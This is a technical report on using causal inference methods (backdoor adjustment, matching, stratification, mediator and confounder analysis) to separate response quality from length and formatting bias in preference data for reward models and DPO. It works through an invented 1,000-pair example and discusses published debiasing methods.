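# Causal adjustment of preference data for length, style and formatting

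## Preference data and the causal terms needed to examine it

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another AI model judged better. Developers train language models on many thousands of these judgments so that the models produce more of what the judges liked. The judgments depend on quality, but also on length, the use of lists and bold type, and a warm or confident tone. A model trained on them can learn these surface features along with quality, or instead of it.

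Causal adjustment is a group of statistical methods that epidemiologists, economists and statisticians developed for problems such as judging from hospital records alone whether a drug works, when sicker patients got more of it. The similar concern with preference data is that better responses also tend to be longer, and the aim is to find out how much of a win came from quality and how much from length.

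### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks which response the judge preferred. Usually a developer samples both responses from the model in training, or from a closely related model, and shows them to an annotator side by side. Lambert (2026) describes the common formats in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a five-point scale, the annotator can call either response better or much better, or declare a tie. An eight-point scale, which some early projects used, has no midpoint and doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard how strong the preference was and label one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some pairs are never compared directly. In UltraFeedback, a large synthetic dataset, each prompt has several rated responses, and the highest-rated one is paired with a random lower-rated one.

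The label "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the other in its pair. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Often there is also no clear answer as to which is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project that bought its labels from Scale AI, reports that its comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. It also warns that this kind of training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting among those quirks and thinks they are easier to detect and mitigate than others, such as annotators' liking for flattery.

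### From labels to a trained model

The standard way to use the labels is to turn them into a score. Developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole thing to give chosen responses higher numbers than rejected ones. This is a reward model. What connects the numbers to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

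$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

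$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 adds 0.13 to the total. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. It can also misrepresent people's preferences. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. The main problem for this report, though, is that the loss doesn't depend on *why* a response won. If chosen responses tend to be longer, then scoring longer responses higher lowers the loss, whether or not any annotator cared about length.

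In the next stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

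The language model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is included because a reward model is only accurate on text that resembles its training data. The penalty slows optimization toward a flawed reward but does not correct the reward. This matters in practice because a reward based only on length has nearly matched a learned reward in training experiments.

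Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to the objective above,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the best model is the old model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the score gives

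$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can practically compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. That leaves a loss made entirely of the language model's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

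Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers adopted DPO because it is simple and takes little compute. Lambert names Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant.

DPO has the same problem with the labels because it uses the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so the language model learns a correlation between length and winning directly. With a separate reward model, a developer can inspect the score and correct it for length before training the language model on it. DPO removes this convenient chance to intervene. Its score is implicit in the ratio of the two probabilities, and by the time anyone can read a trained score, the language model has already learned from the labels.

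### Why the labels count as observational

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. In an observational study, researchers "merely record data, rather than controlling it" (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016, *Causal Inference in Statistics*).

Preference collection is in some respects an experiment, because crowdsourcing platforms commonly assign texts to annotators at random. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) bases its training method on this random assignment. The paper distinguishes between a text's average rating among the people who happened to read it and the average it would get if the whole population read it. The two can differ a good deal on an open website, since people who enjoy hate speech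 both seek it out and rate it highly, but they are the same under random assignment. The 2019 project with Scale AI randomised the order in which samples appeared in its final evaluation, so that neither model could gain from always coming first.

Neither of these randomizations applies to features within the text. The model generates a response's length, bullet points and tone in the same pass as its facts, and nobody randomly assigns one accurate answer to be long and another to be short. If a model writes more on topics where it is more accurate, length and accuracy are correlated, and the annotator judges them together.

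Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a comparison with medicine in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative population. In common practice, users instead write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Random assignment would still not separate the features of each response from one another, so they also call for data collection in which researchers deliberately vary chosen features.

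Gathering more of the same data does not remove the bias. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a model judge that favours long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. More judgements from it only make the biased estimate more precise.

### The causal vocabulary

A potential outcome is the result that would follow under a given treatment, whether or not the treatment happened. Suppose an annotator preferred a 400-word answer to a 150-word one. Her label for that pair is one potential outcome, and the label she would have given if the long answer had made the same points in 150 words is another. Only the first label is observed. This limitation is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). Because of it, researchers cannot measure a treatment's effect on a single choice and must instead estimate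 average effects over many choices.

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a population, an exposure, an outcome and a summary measure. An example is "the average change in the first response's chance of winning, over the prompts in this dataset, if it were 100 words longer with its content unchanged". "The effect of length" is too vague to be an estimand, partly because it leaves open whether padding counts as added length or only added detail does.

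A confounder is, loosely, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who use a chatbot. Experts ask about niche topics, which draws answers with more jargon, and they also like such answers more than other users do. Expertise therefore affects both what the annotator sees and what she picks, which makes jargon look more popular than it is. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) proposes a stricter definition, under which a confounder precedes the treatment and belongs to some minimal set of variables sufficient to remove the bias. Researchers disagree about whether length is a confounder when the treatment is accuracy.

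A mediator is a variable on the causal path from cause to effect. For example, if numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow and annotators prefer it for that reason, ease of following is the mediator. Comparing only recipes that are equally easy to follow would remove the effect being measured, so numbering the steps would appear to do little.

A collider is a common *effect* of two variables, and holding it fixed creates an association between them where none existed. Suppose that half of all responses are accurate, half are neatly formatted, and the two traits are unrelated. A data team then discards every response that has neither trait. All the remaining messy responses are accurate, because the inaccurate ones were discarded, but only half of the neat ones are. Neat formatting therefore looks like a sign of inaccuracy, and an analyst who receives only the finished dataset cannot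 tell that the screening created this association.

Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data. Bulbulia distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from those that cannot exist. For example, a dataset may happen to contain no short, correct answers about tax law, and collecting more data can fill that gap. But more data cannot supply a ten-word response that names all fifty US states, because no such response is possible.

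Thin overlap can reduce a reward model's accuracy well before overlap fails completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained Bradley–Terry reward models on UltraFeedback texts, with labels that they computed by a fixed rule from two ratings, truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the ratings in training, then tested the models on familiar data and on pairs where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on familiar data and 64.5% on the negatively correlated pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%, so the gap doubled from 4.8 points to 9.8. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.7 points, so testing on that data alone would barely have revealed the problem. In the original UltraFeedback data, the correlation is 0.63.

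### The backdoor adjustment

When the confounders are known and measured, there is a formula for removing their influence. Draw an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A backdoor path is a route between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing *into* the treatment, such as the one from jargon back to expertise and on to the label. A set of variables $z$ is good enough for adjustment if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the treatment itself affects. For a set like that, Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*, give the adjustment, here with $do(x)$ for setting the treatment to $x$ by intervention, as

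$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

To compute the adjusted rate, we split the data into groups by $z$, find how often the outcome occurs under treatment $x$ in each group, and average these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The raw rate $P(y \mid x)$ averages the same group rates but weights each group by its share of the cases that received treatment $x$.

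Invented numbers for the medical case show how much the weights can matter. Suppose every answer, technical or plain, competes against the same stock reply. Technical answers beat it 80% of the time when an expert judges and 40% otherwise. Experts are 20% of users but receive 60% of the technical answers because of what they ask. The raw win rate of technical answers is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%. The adjusted rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. A developer who trusted the raw rate would train the model towards technical answers, which would narrowly lose to the stock reply if all users received them.

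The calculation is simple once the groups exist. It is harder to justify the assumption that expertise is the only common cause, because no amount of this kind of data can confirm it. The calculation also requires overlap, because a group that never received a technical answer has no win rate for technical answers to include in the average.

### A thousand pairs

A made-up dataset of 1,000 preference pairs will serve as a test case for the methods that follow. Each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate response, and the two responses differ in length.

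| | Pairs | Accurate response wins | Inaccurate response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate response is the longer | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| Accurate response is the shorter | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

The accurate response wins 75% of the time. The longer response wins 640 times in the first group and 90 times in the second, for a total of 730, or 73%.

A reward model could fit these labels almost as well from length alone as from accuracy alone. If its only input were which response is accurate, the best Bradley–Terry fit would score the accurate one 1.10 higher, with an average loss of 0.56. If its only input were length, the best fit would score the longer one 0.99 higher, with a loss of 0.58. Giving the two responses equal odds would result in a loss of 0.69. A language model trained against the length-only score would learn to write longer responses.

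Accuracy and length cannot each account for their whole figure, because 640 of the wins appear in both counts. The table alone cannot show how much of the 75% is due to accuracy and how much of the 73% is due to length, because that depends on what kind of variable length is.

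## Whether length is a confounder, a mediator or part of quality

An analyst needs a causal diagram before adjusting for length, because an adjustment that removes bias under one diagram can add bias under another. In the 1,000 pairs, the accurate response wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 55% when it is shorter. At least three diagrams fit these results. Accuracy is the treatment and the label is the outcome in all of them, but they differ in what causes the gap between the two win rates.

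### Three diagrams for one table

Suppose every pair compares a response from a strong model with one from a weak model. The strong model is usually the accurate one, and it always writes more and writes more clearly. Annotators care about accuracy and clarity and ignore length. In the causal graph, arrows run from model strength to accuracy, length and clarity, and from accuracy and clarity to the label, but no arrow leaves length. Model strength is a common cause of length and the label.

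The raw 75% win rate then overstates the effect of accuracy, because some of those wins came from clarity. Adjusting for length helps here, even though length itself has no effect, because the strong model always writes the longer response. Half of all responses are the longer one in their pair, so the backdoor formula weights longer and shorter responses equally, and the adjusted win rate is (80% + 55%) / 2, or 67.5%. If the strong model wrote the longer response only most of the time, length would be an imperfect proxy for which model wrote the response, and some of the bias would remain.

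Now suppose that a single model wrote all the answers. A correct answer often needs a step or an exception that a wrong answer leaves out, and annotators like to see it. In the 200 pairs where the correct answer is shorter, it needed nothing extra and had no such advantage. Accuracy leads to fuller content, which affects both the length and the label. Fuller content is the mediator and length is its by-product, but holding length fixed still removes part of the effect that accuracy has through fuller content. The developer wants the total effect of accuracy, including that part, so the raw 75% is the right figure.

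In the remaining diagram, annotators skim and take a long answer as a sign of effort, even if the extra words are padding, so an arrow runs directly from length to the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a similar account of length bias, in which annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better or more comprehensive ones. The developer now wants to know how often the accurate response would win if length favoured neither side. This is a controlled direct effect, the effect of one feature when another is held at a fixed value.

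The table has no pairs of equal length, so a model has to fill the gap. Give the accurate response a bonus of $a$ in its Bradley–Terry score and the longer response a bonus of $b$. Then

$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

which gives $a = 0.79$ and $b = 0.59$. At equal length, the accurate response would win 69% of the time. Between two equally accurate responses, the longer would win 64%.

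| Diagram | Estimand | Accurate response wins | Padded response beats an equally good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Effect of accuracy with the writer held fixed | 67.5% | 50% |
| Mediator | Total effect of accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Labeller rewards length | Effect of accuracy at equal length | 69% | 64% |

The win rates for accuracy are fairly close, but the last column matters a lot for training a model. Annotators prefer padding only under the labeller diagram.

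A reward model can learn to prefer longer responses even when length has no effect on preference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a common cause that drives both content quality and length, with a preference that depends on content alone. The reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of content. It gives length a positive weight because length carries some of the information lost to the noise, so padding raises the reward. After causal adjustment, the weight is about zero, which is correct in this simulation because length has no effect on preference, but nobody can assume the same about real annotators.

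More statistics from the same table would not identify the causal diagram. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) show this with four small datasets in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*. In all four, regressing the outcome on the exposure gives a slope of 1, the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a third variable, and plots of the data don't reveal that variable's causal role. When the third variable is a confounder, the true effect is 0.5, and adjusting for the variable recovers it. When it is a mediator, the total effect is 1, but adjustment gives 0. When it is a collider, the true effect is also 1, but adjustment gives 0.55.

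They advise adjusting only for variables fixed before the exposure. This works well in medicine. For example, *Causal Confirmation Measures* accepts the group-by-group result for a kidney stone treatment, because stone size is a confounder, but accepts the overall result when the third variable is blood pressure, which the treatment changes. The advice is much less useful for text, because a language model generates an answer word by word, which determines its accuracy and length together, so neither clearly comes first.

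### Over-adjustment

If length is a mediator, correcting for it is over-adjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, define this as adjustment that increases bias instead of reducing it. They stress that what counts as over-adjustment depends on the estimand. Holding a mediator fixed is a mistake when estimating a total effect but can be correct when estimating a controlled direct effect.

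Adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate an effect, although epidemiologists have often assumed that this mistake only makes effects look smaller. Smit and colleagues show this with a simulated study of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, higher education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Its total effect is to increase the risk by 2 percentage points. After adjustment for smoking, the increase appears to be 13 points, because the adjustment removes the protective route. In general, adjustment shrinks the estimated effect if the removed route works in the same direction as the others, and enlarges it or even changes its sign if the route works against them.

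In the 1,000 pairs, fuller content helps the accurate response win, so adjusting for length lowers its win rate towards 50%. The opposite could happen on a help desk whose customers want one-line answers. If accurate answers there need more words and longer answers get fewer votes, adjusting for length would overstate how much the labels reward accuracy overall.

Adjusting for length causes a worse problem if something unrecorded affects both length and the label. Suppose correct answers need more words, and worked examples also add words and please annotators. If a correct and an incorrect answer are the same length, the incorrect one is more likely to include examples, because it would otherwise tend to be shorter. Among answers of equal length, correct ones therefore tend to have fewer examples, which makes accuracy look less valuable than it is. Length is a collider in this case, and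 comparing only equally long answers creates the bias. The 69% in the table above holds only if there is no such unrecorded feature.

Adding length to a Bradley–Terry model and checking whether the coefficient on accuracy moves is not a reliable test for confounding. Smit and colleagues point out that odds ratios can change when an analyst adjusts for a variable that is neither a confounder, a mediator nor a collider, and Bradley–Terry coefficients are log odds ratios. Suppose accuracy always adds 2 to the score difference, and a second feature, unrelated to accuracy, adds 2 or subtracts 2 equally often. The accurate response wins 98% of the time in half the pairs and 50% in the other half, or 74% overall. The coefficient on accuracy is 1.05 in a fit without the second feature and 2 in a fit with it, although there is no confounding. Average win rates don't change when the model adjusts for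 such a feature.

### Where researchers put length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, call length a confounding factor. Their diagram shows it as a nuisance feature that affects the learned reward and is correlated with the prompt and response. They offer two possible reasons for the correlation, a shared cause and annotators' preference for longer text. These imply different causal diagrams and estimands, but the paper proposes the same remedy for both, a reward model that leaves length out. In a plot of 4,000 responses, a standard reward model gave higher scores to longer ones. This is good evidence that the reward model relied on length, but the same pattern would appear whether length was a confounder, a mediator or part of quality.

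*RRM* (2024) also treats length as an artifact and aims for a reward that is independent of it. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, that framework assumes that any feature of a response that doesn't depend on the prompt is spurious. This assumption rules out a causal diagram in which length is a mediator.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for length as a mediator. Hu and colleagues split quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval benchmark's 805 instructions and also judge the answers. Its detailed answers beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. But when they pasted the same answer three times, tripling the length without adding information, the win rate fell below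 50%.

So GPT-4 did not reward length regardless of content. I would give this result more weight if the padding had been subtler, since an answer that repeats itself twice is easy to notice.

Their measure of information also rose steadily with word count, so the detailed answers differed from the concise ones in both length and information. In one of their examples, GPT-4 chose a long answer over a short one that human voters preferred.

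Responses also grow longer in training without preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on rubrics, which are checklists that a grader applies to each response. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and responses that satisfied more of them tended to be longer. Items that require something to be absent showed no such link. Responses can therefore grow longer because they mention more things, even if nobody prefers long answers.

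Frauen and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the confounder, the pair of responses as the treatment and the preference as the outcome. A request to explain a tax rule draws long answers and also makes the annotator want detail, so an analysis that pools it with requests for a date or a name will mix these two effects. Comparing responses within one kind of prompt avoids this problem, but it does not separate length from accuracy, because both are part of the treatment.

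Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count the prompt as part of the treatment too, and look for confounders in the annotators. They write that unconfoundedness is "about who scores the texts and not their contents." An annotator's expertise or objective, such as judging helpfulness or harmlessness, can violate it. Length cannot violate it because length is a latent feature of the treatment, meaning a property of the text that may influence the annotator but that the dataset doesn't list.

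Much of this disagreement is about the estimand. If a study estimates how annotators would respond to a whole text, length cannot be a confounder, and randomly assigning texts to annotators is enough. To estimate which property of the text made annotators prefer it, a study has to hold the other properties fixed, because they can bias the result as confounders do, whatever an author calls them. Training a model calls for this second kind of estimate, since the model can change one property without the others.

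### What it takes to treat length as a feature

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions that would let a developer predict preferences for texts no annotator has judged. The potential label $L(x; y, y')$ is the label an annotator would give to responses $y$ and $y'$ on prompt $x$. Consistency means the recorded label is the potential label for the texts she received. Unconfoundedness means her potential labels are independent of which texts she received.

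The usual overlap condition would then require every possible prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing, which is hopeless for language. They replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency holds if a text affects the annotator only through a limited set of features. Some of these, $Z^X$, belong to the prompt, such as its topic. Others, $Z^T$, belong to the response, such as its correctness, style and length. Latent overlap holds if every combination of these features can occur:

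$$0 < P\big(Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T,\; Z^X = z^X\big) < 1$$

Given all this, the expected label for an unseen pair equals the average label among observed pairs with the same features:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid Z^X = z^X,\, Z^T = z^T,\, Z'^T = z'^T\big]$$

The framework also defines an estimand for a single feature, the average marginal component effect. For length, this is the chance that a long response beats a short one that matches it in every other feature, averaged over some mix of those other features. The analyst chooses the mix, so two analysts can report different effects of length from the same data without either making an error. The 64% in the labeller diagram is a quantity of this kind.

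Latent sufficiency is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. In the common-cause diagram, an analyst who includes accuracy and length but omits clarity will attribute to length the wins that were due to clarity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that omitting any feature that influences the reward leads to this sort of bias, and they concede that a complete list is implausible. It is more sensible to place length in the treatment than among the confounders, but the analyst still has to measure everything correlated with length.

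Latent overlap is difficult for a different reason, which is that some combinations of traits are rare. In one of their examples, few complete answers are also succinct, because completeness usually needs elaboration. Their UltraFeedback experiment isolates this difficulty. A formula generated the labels, with a weight of one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, so both traits affected the label and there were no annotators to introduce confounding. Each reward model was trained on 15,000 pairs. As the correlation between the two traits in the training data rose, the models became less accurate on negatively correlated pairs.

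Accuracy on the shifted pairs fell steadily as the training correlation rose, from 64.5% at zero to 62.0% at 0.3 and 59.7% at 0.6. The correlation in the real data is 0.63. At 0.6, accuracy on familiar pairs was 67.8%. Some of this gap isn't due to the correlation, since there was already a gap at zero. In the shifted pairs, one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, which makes them harder to judge.

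Pairs of that kind are also the ones that teach a model how to weigh two traits. When one response is better on both, any positive weights predict the right winner. For normally distributed differences with correlation $\rho$, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of pairs in which the traits conflict as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of pairs in which the two attributes conflict is 50% at zero correlation, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. In the 1,000-pair table, accuracy and length conflict in 20% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. The experiment didn't test length, so its accuracy figures don't apply directly to length, but a dataset like that table would give a reward model little to learn from.

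### When longer answers are better

Readers want different lengths for different tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that peaks at an ideal level of conciseness, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a debiasing method but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers.

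Overcorrecting for length can also do harm. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared the scores for a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, with those for a correct answer in either an ordinary version (171 words) or a verbose one (477 words). An older reward model performed at chance with the ordinary version and much better with the verbose one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, had the reverse bias and could score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed. Reward could still be related to length overall, since a long answer that gets more right could score higher.

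Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the role of length vary with the prompt. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation or ALBM, adds three small output layers to one language model. One produces a quality score $q$, one a length score $l$, and one reads only the prompt and produces a weight $p$. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\, l(x,y)$$

Training fits this reward to the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and also fits $q$ and $l$ to them separately. Another term pushes the correlation between $q$ and response length towards zero and increases the correlation between $l$ and length. A final term keeps the two layers' weights orthogonal so that they use different information.

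Bu and colleagues trained on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared ALBM with a standard reward model and two corrections for length. One is the length balancing of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which balances the data so that the chosen response is longer than the rejected one about as often as it is shorter. The other is ODIN, which learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score.

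| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when the chosen response is shorter | Errors when the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the two older corrections suppress a legitimate preference, because errors more than double on length-sensitive pairs. But they count a pair as length-sensitive if the annotators preferred the longer response. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on such pairs, even if the annotators were biased. The same objection applies to the drop in overall accuracy, since the test labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels.

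The results after reinforcement learning are more persuasive. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained with ALBM won 37% of comparisons against one trained with the standard reward model, lost 28% and tied the rest. Its responses were shorter on average (228 against 261), so a preference for longer responses cannot easily explain the result. The model trained with length balancing averaged 125, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%, while the one trained with ODIN won about as often as it lost.

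ALBM's advantage in reward accuracy is less dependable. It beat the standard reward model on one other dataset, RM-static, by 65.1% to 63.4%, but trailed it on Stack, a set of technical questions, by 59.1% to 60.7%. It also trailed slightly when Bu and colleagues replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter model with Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B. Length balancing does not always hurt, either. In *A Long Way to Go*, balancing the Stack data produced outputs that were shorter than the starting model's and did better in simulated preference tests.

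ALBM's main weakness is that the weight $p$ comes from the same labels as the rest of the method. It will be high for legal prompts if annotators want detail in answers about legal problems, but also if they can't follow the law and vote for whichever answer looks more thorough. Bu and colleagues tested ALBM on four categories of questions, including baking and legal advice, and found that its reliance on length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. But human ratings would correlate with length under any of the three diagrams.

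## Matching and stratifying pairs on length and format

Matching and stratification hold length fixed by comparing accurate and inaccurate responses only within groups of similar length, then averaging over the groups. The epidemiology paper *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012) describes this as comparing "like with like". The analyst doesn't have to assume a formula for how length affects the label, but still needs a causal diagram, because grouping by length removes everything that varies with length, including useful content.

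### From features to strata

The analyst starts by measuring the features that may have influenced the judge. A short program can count words and list markers, but measuring tone requires a classifier or a human reader. She then divides each feature into bins, such as 0–100 words and 101–200 words, and groups responses with the same combination of bins into a stratum. Within each stratum, she compares how often accurate and inaccurate responses win. She drops any stratum that contains only accurate or only inaccurate responses, because it allows no comparison. She then averages the results across the remaining strata, either by giving each stratum a weight or by discarding surplus pairs until the strata have the sizes she wants.

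The 1,000 pairs have only two strata. Among the longer responses, accurate ones win 80% of the time and inaccurate ones 45%. Among the shorter responses, the figures are 55% and 20%. The gap is 35 points in both strata, compared with 50 points (75% against 25%) in the raw data. The other 15 points arise because the accurate response is usually the longer one. Whether those 15 points are bias depends on the causal diagram.

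The raw 75% gives the first stratum four times the weight of the second. Weighting them equally gives the 67.5% found earlier for the common-cause diagram. It also lowers the longer response's win rate from 73% to 62.5%, the average of 80% and 45%.

One way to get there is to keep a random 200 of the 800 pairs in the larger stratum. This loses 600 pairs. The other way is to keep every pair and count each of the 800 as 0.625 of a pair and each of the 200 as 2.5. Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, and the usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

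$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

The standard error of the 67.5% is about 1.9 points with weighting and 2.3 points with discarding. To train a reward model on the weighted data, a developer multiplies each pair's loss by its weight. Discarding requires no change to the training code.

Neither method removes a preference for longer responses from the labels. In a Bradley–Terry fit with length as the only input, the length coefficient falls from 0.99 to 0.51 because it no longer absorbs part of the effect of accuracy. But when the fit includes both accuracy and length, their coefficients remain 0.79 and 0.59. A weight multiplies the wins and losses within a stratum equally, so the odds there do not change.

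### Balancing length against the label

Most preference datasets don't record which response is accurate, so developers usually balance length against the label instead of against accuracy. They discard pairs until the chosen response is the longer one half the time. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between cohort and case-control studies. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* explains that matching breaks the association between the confounders and the exposure in a cohort study, and between the confounders and the outcome in a case-control study.

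In the 1,000 pairs, the longer response wins 730 times and loses 270 times. Discarding 460 of its wins at random leaves 540 pairs.

| | Pairs kept | Accurate response wins | Longer response wins | Length bonus in a fit with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1,000 | 75% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Equal weights for the two strata | 1,000 (effective 640) | 67.5% | 62.5% | 0.59 |
| 200 pairs from each stratum | 400 | 67.5% | 62.5% | 0.59 |
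| Length balanced against the label | 540 | 64% | 50% | −0.40 |

Balancing length against the label, so that the longer response wins 50% of pairs, turns the length bonus into a penalty. Between two equally accurate responses, the shorter one would win 60% of the time. Accurate responses are usually longer in these data, so the longer response would win 61% of the 1,000 pairs even if annotators gave no credit for length. A 50% target therefore overcorrects. The bonus for accuracy stays at 0.79, so a reward model could still learn accuracy from the balanced data, but it would also learn to penalize long answers.

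### Exact, coarsened and propensity-score matching

Exact matching pairs each treated unit with a control unit that has identical values on every measured variable. It needs no further assumptions about those variables, but it seldom finds enough matches. A 212-word response with four bullet points may have no exact match in the dataset.

Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, recommend coarsened exact matching. The analyst temporarily replaces each value with its bin, matches exactly on the bins, and drops any stratum that lacks either treated or control units. She then restores the original values, so that a later regression can adjust for small differences within a bin. Each treated unit keeps a weight of 1. A control unit in stratum $s$ receives

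$$w = \frac{m_C}{m_T} \cdot \frac{m_T^s}{m_C^s}$$

where $m_T$ and $m_C$ are the total numbers of matched treated and control units, and $m_T^s$ and $m_C^s$ are the numbers in that stratum. If accuracy is the treatment, each long inaccurate response in the 1,000 pairs gets a weight of 800/200, or 4, and each short one gets 200/800, or 0.25. The weighted win rate of inaccurate responses is then 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, or 40%. This is 35 points below the accurate responses' 75%, the same gap as before.

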